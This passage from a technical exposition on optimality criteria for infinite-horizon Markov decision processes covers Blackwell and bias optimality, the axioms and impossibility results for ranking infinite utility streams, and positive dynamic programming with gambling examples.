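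Averaging can also turn a strict catching-up ranking into a tie. Suppose D_T, the cumulative lead of u over v, is 1 at dates 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 at all other dates. Catching-up ranks u strictly higher, but the average of D_T tends to 0, so the streams tie under average overtaking. Two stationary policies with equal gains in a finite MDP can't produce such a pair, because their D_T is a repeating pattern plus a part that converges. For the same reason, the uniform and the discounted averages of D_T agree for stationary policies.

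Denardo and Miller confirmed Veinott's conjecture that every finite MDP has a stationary policy that is optimal under his criterion. Results by them and Steven Lippman show that the criterion is equivalent to 1-optimality in finite models. Unlike overtaking, the criterion therefore always gives a best policy, even when rival policies can depend on the date. In the lottery, p_{T+1} is at least (1 − p_T)/4 whatever tickets the player buys. Averaging this inequality over many dates shows that the long-run average of p is at least 1/5. Always buying cheap tickets attains this bound, so it is average-overtaking optimal. The alternating player, whose p averages 2/7, is ahead at every second date but behind by more at the dates in between.

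Jonsson's axiomatic results also give some guidance on choosing between these criteria and overtaking. If a criterion satisfies a few conditions, any stationary policy that is best among stationary policies by that criterion is also average-overtaking optimal among them.

### Why every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy

Blackwell proved that a Blackwell-optimal stationary policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, describe the usual argument. It relies on the facts that the discounted value of a stationary policy is a simple function of γ and that a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies.

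In a model with N states, the discounted values of such a policy satisfy one linear equation per state, v(s) = r(s) + γ · (expected v at the next state). Solving these N equations by Cramer's rule gives each v(s) as a ratio of two polynomials in γ, whose denominator is never zero for γ below 1. The difference between two policies' values at a state is also such a ratio, and its numerator has degree at most 2N − 1. If the numerator is zero at every γ, the two policies are equally good at that state at every discount factor. Otherwise, it is zero at no more than 2N − 1 points. In a three-state model, the ranking of two policies at a given state can therefore change at most five times as γ goes from 0 to 1.

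There are finitely many policies and states, so there are finitely many such crossings. Let γ* be the largest one below 1, and pick any γ between γ* and 1. By the theorem for discounted MDPs, some stationary policy is optimal at that γ from every starting state, even among history-dependent policies. No two policies change order above γ*, so this policy has the highest value among stationary policies at every discount factor between γ* and 1. By the same theorem, it is optimal among all policies at each of those discount factors, so it is Blackwell-optimal.

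The proof also shows that the interval from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many segments, with one stationary policy optimal throughout each. In the three-state example with c = 1.5, A is optimal for γ up to 1/3 and B is optimal from there on. For c = 1.01 the change comes at about 0.98, and the threshold rises to 1 as c falls to 1. The proof guarantees that the last segment exists but gives no useful estimate of where it starts, so anyone computing the policy by choosing a large γ can't tell from the proof how large is enough.

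### From the gain to Blackwell optimality

The discounted total of a stationary policy can also be written as a series in 1 − γ:

gain/(1 − γ) + bias + k₁(1 − γ) + k₂(1 − γ)² + ...

As γ approaches 1, the gain term grows without limit, the bias stays fixed, and the other terms shrink to 0. The bias is the total by which the policy's rewards exceed its gain, averaged over horizons if that total oscillates. For option A, the total of u_t − 1 runs 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., so the bias is 1/2. For option B it runs c − 1, c, c − 1, c, ..., so the bias is c − 1/2. The exact discounted totals are 1/(1 − γ) + 1/(1 + γ) for A and 1/(1 − γ) + c − 1/(1 + γ) for B. Expanding 1/(1 + γ) around γ = 1 gives the coefficient after the bias.

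| Option | Gain | Bias | Coefficient k₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B | 1 | c − 1/2 | −1/4 |

For γ close to 1, a larger gain outweighs any difference in the later terms. Policies with equal gains are compared by bias, those with equal biases by k₁, then by k₂, and so on. A gain-optimal policy has the largest gain from every state. A bias-optimal policy also has the largest bias among gain-optimal policies, which in a finite MDP is equivalent to being 1-optimal or average-overtaking optimal. A Blackwell-optimal policy is best under all the criteria in this sequence. Only finitely many of them matter, because each policy's discounted value is a ratio of polynomials in γ, so two policies that agree on enough terms have the same value at every γ.

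In the three-state example, A and B are both gain-optimal for every c. Only A is bias-optimal when c is below 1, and only B is when c is above 1. At c = 1 both are bias-optimal, but only A remains optimal when k₁ is also compared. The criteria beyond bias optimality all concern differences that vanish in the limit, so a planner without time preference can stop at the bias.

A bias-optimal policy is also not much harder to compute than a gain-optimal one. *Computing a Bias-Optimal Policy in a Discrete-Time Markov Decision Problem* splits the task into three simple MDPs, each solvable by linear programming or by policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy. The lottery shows why ordinary MDP methods are enough. Every ticket-buying policy has a gain of 0, and the expected total is minus the probability of an uncollected prize. Finding the policy with the largest bias therefore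 means minimising the long-run share of dates that end with an uncollected prize, which is a long-run average problem with the same states and actions.

### Other ways of averaging over time

The running average of a stream's rewards may not converge, and assigning the stream a long-run value then requires a choice. Abraham Neyman proved in 2023 that a single Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every patient valuation that satisfies the "time value of money" principle, so the choice among these valuations doesn't matter for finding a best policy. A valuation here assigns a number to every bounded stream, is additive, and gives the stream (1, 1, 1, ...) the value 1. Under the principle, a stream whose partial sums are at least as large as another's at every date has at least as large a value. A valuation is patient if setting the first few rewards of (1, 1, 1, ...) to 0 leaves the value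 at 1. Every patient valuation that satisfies the principle gives a stream a value between the lower and upper limits of its running average.

Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, show that the condition is essential. In their example, the decision maker chooses at every odd date either a reward of 1 now and 0 at the next date, or 0 now and 1 at the next date. The evaluation gives each date weight 0 but the set of all dates weight 1. Half of the weight is spread evenly over the odd dates. The set of multiples of 2 has the other half, and so does the set of multiples of 4, of 8 and of every higher power of 2.

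The decision maker can collect the even half in full by taking the later reward only on the multiples of 2ⁿ, for any n ≥ 1. This loses a share 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the odd half, so the plan is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. Never taking the later reward, though, loses the whole even half and gives 1/2. One can prove that no strategy attains 1, even with randomisation. The example has only three states and deterministic transitions, so the problem comes from the evaluation, which puts half its weight on a negligible share of all dates.

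### Models with infinitely many states

The existence proof relies on there being finitely many stationary policies. In the stopping problem from the start, stopping at date t earns a prize of 1 − 1/t, and if the state records how long the planner has waited, there are infinitely many stationary policies. With a discount factor of γ, the best stopping date is around 1/√(1 − γ), which is about 10 for γ = 0.99 and 100 for γ = 0.9999. Every discounted problem has an optimal policy, but the best date grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so no policy is optimal for all γ close to 1. There is no 1-optimal policy either, because stopping one date later always raises the prize by an amount that does not depend on γ.

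Flynn (1976), in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, shows that with countably many states, Blackwell's approach and Veinott's are no longer equivalent, and a policy that is optimal under either may fail to maximise the long-run average. This is possible because D_T can swing ever more widely, so its running average can stay above 0 even though D_T itself falls below 0 at some late dates by an amount proportional to T. Flynn gives fairly weak conditions under which both approaches maximise the long-run average, and somewhat stronger ones under which they are equivalent. Jonsson notes that every average-overtaking optimal policy is still 1-optimal in general.

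With infinitely many states, the series in 1 − γ may not exist either. Allowing fractional powers of 1 − γ, which gives a Puiseux series, does not always help. *On the Existence of the Puiseux Expansion of the Discounted Rewards* (Hordijk, Passchier and Spieksma, 1999) gives an example with countably many states in which neither kind of series exists, so there are no coefficients to compare.

Even in a finite model, the argument depends on the planner maximising an expected total. Pitera and Stettner study risk-averse planners who evaluate the total reward through an exponential function. Discounting shrinks the sums at stake as time passes, so such a planner behaves as if less and less risk-averse. The best discounted policy can therefore change from date to date, and it need not be on the finite list of stationary policies. A weaker result holds under the simplifying assumption that every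 transition has positive probability. For each date n there is a threshold below 1 such that, for any discount factor above it, the planner maximises the risk-sensitive long-run average by using at every date the decision rule that is optimal at date n.

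## Equal treatment of dates and the limits on any complete ranking

Average overtaking ranks every pair of stationary policies in a finite MDP, but it doesn't rank every pair of bounded streams. Suppose one stream's lead over another is −1 for the first 9 dates, 1 until date 99, −1 until date 999, 1 until date 9,999, and so on. The running average of the lead then swings forever between about −0.82 and 0.82, so neither stream is at least as good as the other. A better criterion might rank every pair. To find out, economists have listed properties, or axioms, that any reasonable ranking should have, and asked whether a complete ranking can have them.

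### Five axioms

Jonsson collects five axioms from the earlier literature. Each applies to rankings that are transitive but may leave some pairs unranked.

- Strong Pareto: if u is at least as large as v at every date and larger at one, u is strictly better.
- Anonymity: swapping the rewards of two dates leaves a stream equally good.
- Consistency with finite horizons: cut both streams off after date n by setting all later rewards to 0. If the cut-off version of u is strictly better for every n from some date on, u is at least as good as v.
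- Independence of a common first reward: putting the same reward in front of both streams, which delays each by one date, doesn't change their ranking.
- Invariance to a common stream: adding the same stream to both doesn't change their ranking.

| | Catching-up | Average overtaking | Gain | Discounting (γ < 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
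| Consistency with finite horizons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of a common first reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance to a common stream | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranks every pair of bounded streams | No | No | No | Yes |

Every cut-off stream has gain 0, so the gain never ranks one strictly above another and satisfies the consistency axiom only vacuously. Catching-up and average overtaking have a stronger property that, as Jonsson points out, the gain lacks. Under this property, u is at least as good as v if, from some date on, the cut-off versions of u are at least as good as those of v.

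Discounting violates only anonymity, and it is the only criterion in the table that ranks every pair. The theorems below show that these two facts are connected.

### How far equal treatment can go

The anonymity axiom covers a single swap and therefore any finite number of swaps. Extending it to every rearrangement, including those that move infinitely many rewards, contradicts Pareto, though someone who thinks dates are irrelevant might want to do so.

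Rearranging the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) by leaving the first reward in place, moving the 1s at dates 3, 5, 7, ... to dates 2, 3, 5, ..., and moving the 0s at dates 2, 4, 6, ... to dates 4, 6, 8, ... gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). This is the original stream with the 0 at date 2 raised to 1, so it is strictly better under the Pareto principle. Under full anonymity, however, the two streams are equally good because one is a rearrangement of the other. Full anonymity would also make a stream with a 1 every second date equal to one with a 1 every thousandth date, because both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s.

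Indifference to milder infinite rearrangements can also conflict with Pareto. Suppose a ranking is indifferent to swapping dates 1 and 2, dates 3 and 4, and so on. If it also satisfies independence of a common first reward, it must be indifferent to swapping dates 2 and 3, dates 4 and 5, and so on, because adding a first reward moves every pair one date later. Apply both sets of swaps to (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The first set gives (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), and the second turns that into (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which is the original stream with the first 0 raised to 1. The ranking must be indifferent between these two streams, which violates Pareto. Extending anonymity to swaps of neighbouring dates throughout the stream therefore requires giving up either Pareto or the independence axiom.

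A rearrangement is called cyclic if every reward returns to its own date after finitely many repetitions. Swapping neighbours is an example, since doing it twice restores the original order. A cyclic rearrangement can't raise some rewards without lowering others, but combining two of them can. In *Ordering infinite utility streams*, Lauwers (2009) studies maximal anonymity by examining groups of cyclic rearrangements that can't be enlarged, and finds that they involve objects nobody can construct explicitly. There is therefore no obvious stopping point between finite swaps and full anonymity. The results below need only finite swaps.

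### Diamond's conflict with continuity

The oldest impossibility result adds a continuity condition, under which small changes to a stream can't cause a jump in its ranking. In particular, if streams z_1, z_2, ... are all at least as good as x and come ever closer to y, then y is at least as good as x. *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) studied two ways of measuring closeness.

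One way to define convergence of streams is to look at each date separately. The streams (1, 0, 0, ...), (0, 1, 0, ...), (0, 0, 1, ...), ... are equally good by anonymity, and the reward at any given date is eventually 0, so they converge to (0, 0, 0, ...). If the ranking is continuous in this sense, (0, 0, 0, ...) would have to be as good as (1, 0, 0, ...), which contradicts Pareto.

The other way to measure the distance between two streams takes the largest difference at any single date. Moving a reward of 1 further into the future no longer brings the stream closer to zero, but anonymity and Pareto still conflict. Let x list all the fractions from 0 to 1, starting with 1, and let y be the same stream with the first reward lowered to 0. Take the five dates at which x has 1, 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 0, in that order. Moving the 0 to the first of these dates and every other reward to the next one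 gives 1 to the date that had 3/4, 3/4 to the date that had 1/2, and so on. The new stream is a finite rearrangement of x, so by anonymity it is as good as x. It differs from y at only four dates, by 1/4 at each. Using steps of 1/n instead gives a stream that is as good as x and differs from y by at most 1/n at any date. Continuity then makes y at least as good as x, which violates Pareto because y is x with one reward reduced.

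The argument doesn't use completeness, so catching-up isn't continuous in this sense either. This seems a minor drawback, because the condition treats a change of 1/n at each of n dates as small when n is large, even though total reward changes by 1. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute differences over all dates, the rearranged streams stay at distance 1 from y and the contradiction disappears.

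### No numerical score

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no function assigning a real-valued score to every infinite stream can satisfy both Pareto and anonymity, even if continuity is not required. The result holds even when every reward is 0 or 1.

Number the fractions strictly between 0 and 1 as r_1, r_2, r_3, and so on. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream that gives a reward of 1 at date n if r_n is below p, and 0 otherwise. Let y(p) be x(p) with one 0 raised to 1. By Pareto, y(p) scores higher than x(p), which leaves a gap between the two scores.

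If q is larger than p, there are infinitely many fractions between them, so x(q) pays 1 wherever x(p) does and at infinitely many other dates. Moving the extra 1 in y(p) to one of those other dates, if it isn't at one already, leaves the score of y(p) unchanged. x(q) is never below this rearranged stream and is above it infinitely often, so x(q) has a higher score than y(p). The gap for p therefore lies entirely below the gap for q.

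Every real number between 0 and 1 thus has its own gap, no two gaps overlap, and each gap must contain a fraction. But fractions can be numbered one after another and real numbers can't, so there aren't enough fractions for all the gaps, and the scores can't exist.

Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, extended the result to von Weizsäcker's overtaking test, showing that no real-valued function preserves it. In the same streams, y(p) eventually moves ahead of x(p) and stays ahead, as x(q) does with y(p), so the gaps appear again.

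A complete ranking doesn't need a score, however. Alphabetical order ranks every pair of words by comparing the first letter, then the second and so on, and a ranking by gain first and bias second works the same way.

### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying both Pareto and anonymity exist. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) sketches the argument. It starts with a partial ranking that places u above v whenever some rearrangement of finitely many of u's rewards is at least as large as v at every date and larger at one or more. This ranking is transitive and satisfies both axioms, but it leaves many pairs unranked, including (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). A theorem by Edward Szpilrajn implies that the partial ranking can be extended to a complete one.

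Szpilrajn's theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which allows picking an element from each of infinitely many sets even without a rule for choosing it. The proof therefore does not show how the complete ranking orders the two alternating streams.

Zame shows that this is unavoidable. Suppose a complete ranking satisfies both axioms, and generate two streams of 0s and 1s by tossing a fair coin for every entry. If the ranking is measurable, the event that the first stream is strictly better has a well-defined probability. Rearranging finitely many entries doesn't change whether the first stream is better, so by a theorem of Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage this probability is 0 or 1. The second stream is just as likely to be strictly better, and the two probabilities can't both be 1, so both are 0. The streams therefore tie with probability 1.

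It follows that some stream z ties with almost every coin-toss stream. Flipping the first toss of a random stream gives another random stream, which also ties with z with probability 1. The two streams would then tie with each other, but under the Pareto principle the one whose first toss is 1 ranks strictly higher. So the ranking can't be measurable.

In 1970 Robert Solovay built a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The model keeps the usual axioms but replaces the axiom of choice with a weaker one, dependent choice, which allows an infinite sequence of choices made one after another. Zame notes that almost all formal economics and classical analysis need nothing stronger. In Solovay's model no complete ranking satisfies both ranking axioms, so nobody can prove that one exists using dependent choice in place of the axiom of choice. Zame also proves that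 even with the full axiom of choice, no explicitly defined ranking can be proved to satisfy both.

Zame's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* also claims, incorrectly, that under any anonymous ranking almost all pairs of streams fail to be strictly ranked. The error doesn't affect these results. In a correction to the paper, Greinecker and Nielsen adapt Svensson's argument to show that there is a complete anonymous ranking in which two streams tie only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other, so almost all pairs are strictly ranked. Such a ranking still can't be explicitly described.

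Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reaches a similar conclusion without using probability. Each infinite list of switching dates defines two streams. From the first switching date on, the first stream alternates between 1 and 0, starting with 1 and changing at each later switching date, while the second stream has 0 whenever the first has 1, and vice versa. A complete ranking sorts all such lists into two classes, depending on whether the second stream is strictly better.

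If the second stream is better in a list, deleting the list's first date makes the first stream better, because the deletion swaps the roles of the two streams and removes a block of 1s from the one that was worse. With similar deletions, Lauwers proves that every infinite list contains infinite sublists of both classes. Set theorists call a class with this property non-Ramsey, after a theorem that the same Frank Ramsey published in 1928. Adrian Mathias had shown that no such class exists in Solovay's model.

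Weakening the Pareto condition does little to make an explicit complete ranking possible. When rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, the only Pareto condition Zame uses is that raising the reward at every date makes a stream better. Lauwers requires a stream to be better whenever rewards rise at infinitely many dates and fall at none, and his proof works even if the only possible rewards are 0 and 1. With those two rewards, Zame's weaker condition does allow an explicit complete ranking, but his example puts (1, 1, 1, ...) first and ties all other streams.

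Lauwers also describes complete rankings that look almost usable. They rely on a free ultrafilter, a collection of sets of dates that are called "large". For any set of dates, exactly one of that set and the set of remaining dates is large. The overlap of two large sets is large, any set containing a large set is large, and no finite set is large. A stream u is then at least as good as v if the dates at which u's partial sum is at least v's form a large set. This rule makes every pair of streams comparable.

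In the three-state example, option A led by 2 − c at odd dates and trailed by c at even dates. For every c between 0 and 2, A is better if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd dates, and B is better if it contains the set of even dates. We can choose arbitrarily which of the two sets it contains, but nobody can explicitly specify a complete free ultrafilter.

### What the axioms do settle

Any ranking that satisfies Pareto, anonymity and invariance must compare two streams by the ordinary total of their differences when they differ at only finitely many dates. By anonymity, (d, 0, 0, ...) is as good as (0, d, 0, ...). By invariance, we can add (0, −d, 0, ...) to both, so (d, −d, 0, ...) is as good as (0, 0, 0, ...). Adding any other stream to both sides shows that moving an amount d from date 2 to date 1 leaves a stream equally good, and the same holds for any two dates. We can therefore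 move all the differences between the two streams to date 1 and apply Pareto.

Basu and Mitra's utilitarian relation of 2007 goes only slightly further. Under it, u is at least as good as v if there is a date N such that u's total up to N is at least v's and u is at least as large as v at every later date. Every ranking with the three properties must agree with it. It ranks clearing the farmer's field above never clearing, with N = 2. But it can't compare (2, 0, 0, ...) with (0, 1/2, 1/4, ...), whose totals are 2 and 1, because the second stream is larger at every date after the first. It also can't compare a crop that pays 3 every second year with one that pays 1 every year.

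Consistency with finite horizons resolves both cases. The partial sums of (2, 0, 0, ...) are always more than 1 ahead, so it is at least as good. It is strictly better because it would still be ahead if its first reward were 1.5. By the same reasoning, the crop that pays 3 is better, and Jonsson notes that under the five axioms the option with the higher gain is always better.

William Brock's 1970 derivation of the overtaking criterion used a stronger consistency requirement, which the axiom here relaxes, according to Jonsson. If finite-horizon totals alone decide whether one stream is strictly better, the planner is left with overtaking, which doesn't rank two streams when the difference between their running totals keeps changing sign.

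Independence of a common first reward gives some guidance in those cases. In the three-state example, A's stream is u = (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and B's is (c, u), which is u with c put in front. Let c = 0.9 and suppose that (c, u) is at least as good as u. Putting another 0.9 in front of both makes (0.9, 0.9, u) at least as good as (0.9, u), and so at least as good as u. But (0.9, 0.9, u) and u differ only at the first two dates, where they pay 1.8 and 2 in total, so u is strictly better. No ranking that satisfies the axioms can therefore put B level with A or above it when c is below 1, and the reverse argument shows that none can put A level with B or above it when c is above 1. An ultrafilter ranking chooses either B at c = 0.9 or A at c = 1.5, depending on which dates the ultrafilter treats as large, so it must violate the independence axiom.

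Jonsson's theorem generalises this argument. Suppose two stationary policies in a finite MDP have the same gain and produce reward streams u and v, and let D_t be the total lead of u over v through date t. Since u and v differ by D_t − D_{t−1} at date t, u − v equals the stream of leads (D_1, D_2, ...) minus the same stream delayed by one date, with a 0 in front. By invariance, u is at least as good as v exactly when the stream of leads is at least as good as its delayed version. As in the example with c, this requires the average lead to be at least 0, which is the average-overtaking test. The leads of stationary policies settle into a repeating pattern, so their average always exists.

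Therefore, under any ranking that satisfies the five axioms, a policy that is optimal among stationary policies is also average-overtaking optimal among them. The converse fails because catching-up satisfies all five axioms, but neither A nor B is optimal under it when c is between 0 and 2. The theorem covers only comparisons between stationary policies.

Jonsson adds two conditions to get a ranking that coincides with average overtaking on all the streams that stationary policies generate. The ranking must compare every pair of these streams, and it must satisfy a continuity condition that can use the sum of differences between streams, which avoids Diamond's contradiction. Alternatively, Pareto and invariance are enough if we add a "compensation principle", which Jonsson takes from his work with Voorneveld. Under this principle, delaying a stream by one date and inserting its average reward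 at the start leaves it equally good. In the example, u has an average reward of 1 per date, so a reward of exactly 1 compensates for the delay.

### Which property to give up

A planner can accept an incomplete ranking, since choosing a plan requires only one that is at least as good as the rest. How much the gaps matter depends on which pairs go unranked. At c = 0.01, A is ahead by 1.99 at every odd date and behind by 0.01 at every even date. Catching-up can't rank the two options, though few planners would hesitate to choose A. Average overtaking fails to rank two streams only if the average lead keeps changing sign, as in the example with ever longer blocks, where it is much harder to say which stream is better.

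Another option is to restrict the set of streams. Zame and Lauwers show that limiting the rewards to 0 and 1 doesn't help, so the restriction has to apply to how rewards vary over time. *Utilitarianism for infinite utility streams*, by Jonsson and Voorneveld, gives axioms for rankings that agree with the ordinary total wherever the streams, or the differences between them, have a finite sum. Average overtaking also completely ranks a richer set, the streams from stationary policies in a finite MDP. Policies that depend on the date can generate streams outside this set, but in a finite MDP some stationary policy is average-overtaking optimal against those policies too, so the planner has no need to choose a plan from any unranked pair.

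Discounting gives up only anonymity, and some economists have concluded from the impossibility results that there is no alternative. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) report that Kenneth Arrow accepted, "perhaps rather reluctantly", Koopmans' argument that no satisfactory ranking of a sufficiently wide set of streams treats everyone equally. They look instead for an equitable utilitarian objective. They start from an original position, a thought experiment in which people choose without knowing who they will be, and extend it to a population of uncertain size.

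The phrase "sufficiently wide" matters because a planner with a finite MDP never has to rank all bounded streams. The case for discounting is stronger with infinitely many states, where average overtaking may have no optimal policy. But the answer discounting gives then depends on γ, and a planner without time preference has no reason to pick one γ over another. For example, when the prize for stopping at date t is 1 − 1/t, the best stopping date depends on γ.

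## Total reward when every reward is positive or zero

Some problems need none of these rankings because the undiscounted total is enough. If no reward is negative, the partial sums of a stream never fall, so they either converge or grow without bound. The total therefore always exists, although it may be infinite. David Blackwell studied such problems in 1967 under the name positive dynamic programming. *Positive Dynamic Programming* (Peerzada, 2024), a critique of Blackwell's paper, sets out that paper's main results.

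### What the total can compare

In a positive model, every reward is at least 0. The value of a state is the least upper bound of the expected total rewards that policies can earn starting there, even if no policy attains it.

The total of non-negative rewards is the same in whatever order they arrive, even if infinitely many of them change dates. If the total is finite, raising one reward without lowering any other increases it. Ranking streams by total reward therefore satisfies both Pareto and full anonymity when the totals are finite. The streams that produced the conflict between the two conditions all contained infinitely many 1s, so their totals were infinite.

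The criterion cannot rank reward streams whose totals are all infinite, as in the farmer's problem. The positive model suits problems in which the rewards run out, such as searching for something or trying to reach a goal. Suppose a gambler wants to reach a fortune of N before going broke. If the reward is 1 on reaching N and 0 otherwise, the expected total is the probability of success. Ross's *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models* (1972) uses this reward to find the best way to bet.

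### The smallest solution of the Bellman equation

The value v satisfies the undiscounted Bellman equation,

v(s) = the maximum over actions of [reward now + expected v(next state)],

with a least upper bound in place of the maximum if there are infinitely many actions. The equation can have many other solutions, however. Suppose a single state offers two actions. "Wait" pays 0 and leaves everything as it was, and "take" pays 1 and ends the process. The equation is v = max(v, 1), which holds for every number from 1 upwards. The true value is 1, since nobody can earn more than the single payment. With a discount factor γ below 1, the equation would be v = max(γv, 1), and 1 would be its only non-negative solution.

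Blackwell showed that the value is always the smallest non-negative solution. Let u be any non-negative solution, and follow an arbitrary policy for n steps. At each step, u is at least the expected reward plus the expected u of the next state. Applying this n times gives

u(start) ≥ expected reward over n steps + expected u after n steps.

The last term is at least 0, so u is at least the policy's n-step total for every n, and therefore at least its infinite total. This holds for every policy, so the value can't exceed u. In the example, the solution v = 5 corresponds to expecting a reward of 5 at the end of the waiting, but that reward is never received.

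This also explains why value iteration, the repeated Bellman update, should start from zero. After n updates from zero, the result is the best expected total a planner can earn in n steps. Blackwell, Freedman and Orkin prove this under very general conditions in *The Optimal Reward Operator in Dynamic Programming*. These n-step values never decrease with n, because an extra step can't reduce the total, and they never exceed the true value, because any n-step plan can continue for ever without reducing its total. Every policy's infinite total is the limit of its n-step totals, each of which is at most the n-step value. So the n-step values converge to the true value.

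In the example, the updates from zero give 1, 1, 1 and so on. From a starting guess of 5 they stay at 5 forever, because without discounting the updates don't correct a guess that is too high.

### Correct values and bad policies

Even a planner who knows the correct value and always picks an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation can end up with the worst possible total. In the wait-or-take problem, waiting is worth 0 + v = 1 and taking is worth 1, so both actions attain the maximum. Taking the reward a step later gives the same total, but a planner who waits forever earns nothing.

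The earlier stopping problem, in which stopping at step n pays 1 − 1/n, is worse because it has no optimal policy. Ross credits this growing prize to Ralph Strauch. The value is 1 at every step, because a planner can get as close to 1 as desired by waiting long enough to stop. Value iteration from zero gives 1 − 1/n at step n after one update, 1 − 1/(n + 1) after two, and 1 − 1/(n + k − 1) after k. These values converge to 1 but never reach it. With v = 1, stopping is worth 1 − 1/n and continuing is worth 1, so continuing attains the maximum in the Bellman equation at every step. But a planner who always continues earns 0, while stopping at any step after the first earns more.

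The value can also be infinite. Suppose a player can either quit and receive their current wealth as the only reward, or bet all of it with a 0.6 chance of doubling it and a 0.4 chance of losing it. Each bet multiplies expected wealth by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so a plan to quit after n bets has an expected reward of 1.2ⁿ times the initial wealth. For ten bets this is 6.19 times the initial wealth, although the player has only a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of winning every bet and ending with 1,024 times the initial wealth. Since 1.2ⁿ has no upper bound, the value is infinite, and the Bellman equation has no finite non-negative solution. A player who never quits goes broke with probability 1 and earns 0.

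Discounting doesn't necessarily help here, because the rewards are unbounded. At γ = 0.9, quitting after n bets is worth 1.08ⁿ, which also grows without limit.

Randomising, however, can achieve an infinite expected total. Suppose the player quits with probability 1/6 before each bet. The chance of leaving with 2ⁿ times the stake is (1/6) × (1/2)ⁿ, so every n adds 1/6 to the expectation, and the sum is infinite. This policy is formally optimal, although the player leaves with nothing two times out of three. Quitting with probability 1/12 also gives an infinite expectation, so it is equally good by this criterion. Ross constructs a similar model, in which every non-randomised rule based on the state and date has a finite expected total, but one randomised rule has an infinite one. A randomised policy is a mixture of non-randomised ones, so its expected total is an average of theirs. If that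 average is finite, it can't exceed all of their totals. But it can be infinite even when each total is finite, provided the totals have no upper bound.

A player concerned with the likely outcome would bet much less. Ross mentions a result by Leo Breiman for gamblers who can bet any fraction of their wealth. To minimise the expected time to reach a very large fortune, they should bet a fraction roughly equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which is 20% here. After ten such bets, expected wealth is only 1.48 times the starting amount, but the player can never go broke.

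### Conserving and equalizing

When the value is finite, we can say exactly why a policy is not optimal. Hordijk's *Convergent Dynamic Programming* (1975) does this with two conditions adapted from Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage's 1965 book on gambling.

- A policy is conserving if each action it takes attains the maximum in the Bellman equation at the optimal value.
- A policy is equalizing if the expected value of the state reached after n steps goes to 0 as n grows.

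The theorem is that a policy is optimal if and only if it is both conserving and equalizing. The proof uses the same kind of accounting as the value-loss method in growth models. Define the loss from an action as

loss = v(current state) − reward − expected v(next state).

The Bellman equation implies that a loss is never negative. It is 0 exactly when the action is conserving. Adding up over n steps, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

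v(start) = expected rewards so far + expected losses so far + expected v after n steps.

As n grows, the expected total reward over the first n steps converges to the policy's total. The optimal value therefore equals that total plus the losses from poor actions and the value that the policy never collects. Neither of these amounts can be negative, so the policy is optimal only if both are 0.

| Problem and policy | Value | Losses | Never collected | Total |
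|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait or take: take at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait or take: wait for ever | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Growing prize: stop at step 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Growing prize: never stop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the wait-or-take problem, a planner only has to make sure to take the reward eventually. A planner who means to wait but takes the reward by mistake with probability 0.001 at each step is still optimal, because the mistake eventually happens with probability 1. Mistakes can't help as much with the growing prize, because stopping is the only way to collect anything and is never conserving.

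The equalizing condition is needed because rewards are positive. If rewards were costs instead, any policy that follows the Bellman equation would be optimal. Ross notes that in the positive model, following the equation is enough if the expected remaining value shrinks to 0. This holds if, for example, every policy ends the process within a fixed number of steps.

### Testing a policy by its own return

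Blackwell found another test, which does not require knowing the optimal value in advance. In a positive model, a policy is optimal if and only if its expected total reward satisfies the Bellman equation. Waiting for ever fails this test because its total is 0, which does not equal max(0, 1).

Ross gives a short proof that any policy passing the test is optimal. If a policy f passes, then taking any other action once and returning to f is no better than following f from the start. Repeating the argument shows that following any rival for n steps and then returning to f is also no better. What f earns after those n steps is at least 0, so f's total is at least the rival's n-step total. Letting n grow shows that f's total is at least the rival's total. The proof requires f's total to be non-negative, but individual rewards can be negative.

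Suppose the gambler's goal is 4 units, each bet wins with probability 0.4, and stakes are whole numbers. Bold play means staking everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. Its chances of success from 1, 2 and 3 units are 0.16, 0.4 and 0.64. The only alternative worth checking is to stake 1 with a fortune of 2 and then play boldly, which succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.352. This is less than 0.4, so bold play passes the test and is optimal. Timid play, which always stakes 1, succeeds with probability 0.123, 0.308 and 0.585 from the same fortunes. Dubins and Savage proved that bold play is optimal for any goal if the chance of winning each bet is at most 1/2.

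If each bet wins with probability 0.6, the ranking reverses. Starting from 1 unit, timid play reaches the goal with probability 0.415 and bold play with probability 0.36. Ross proves that timid play is best whenever the odds are even or favourable.

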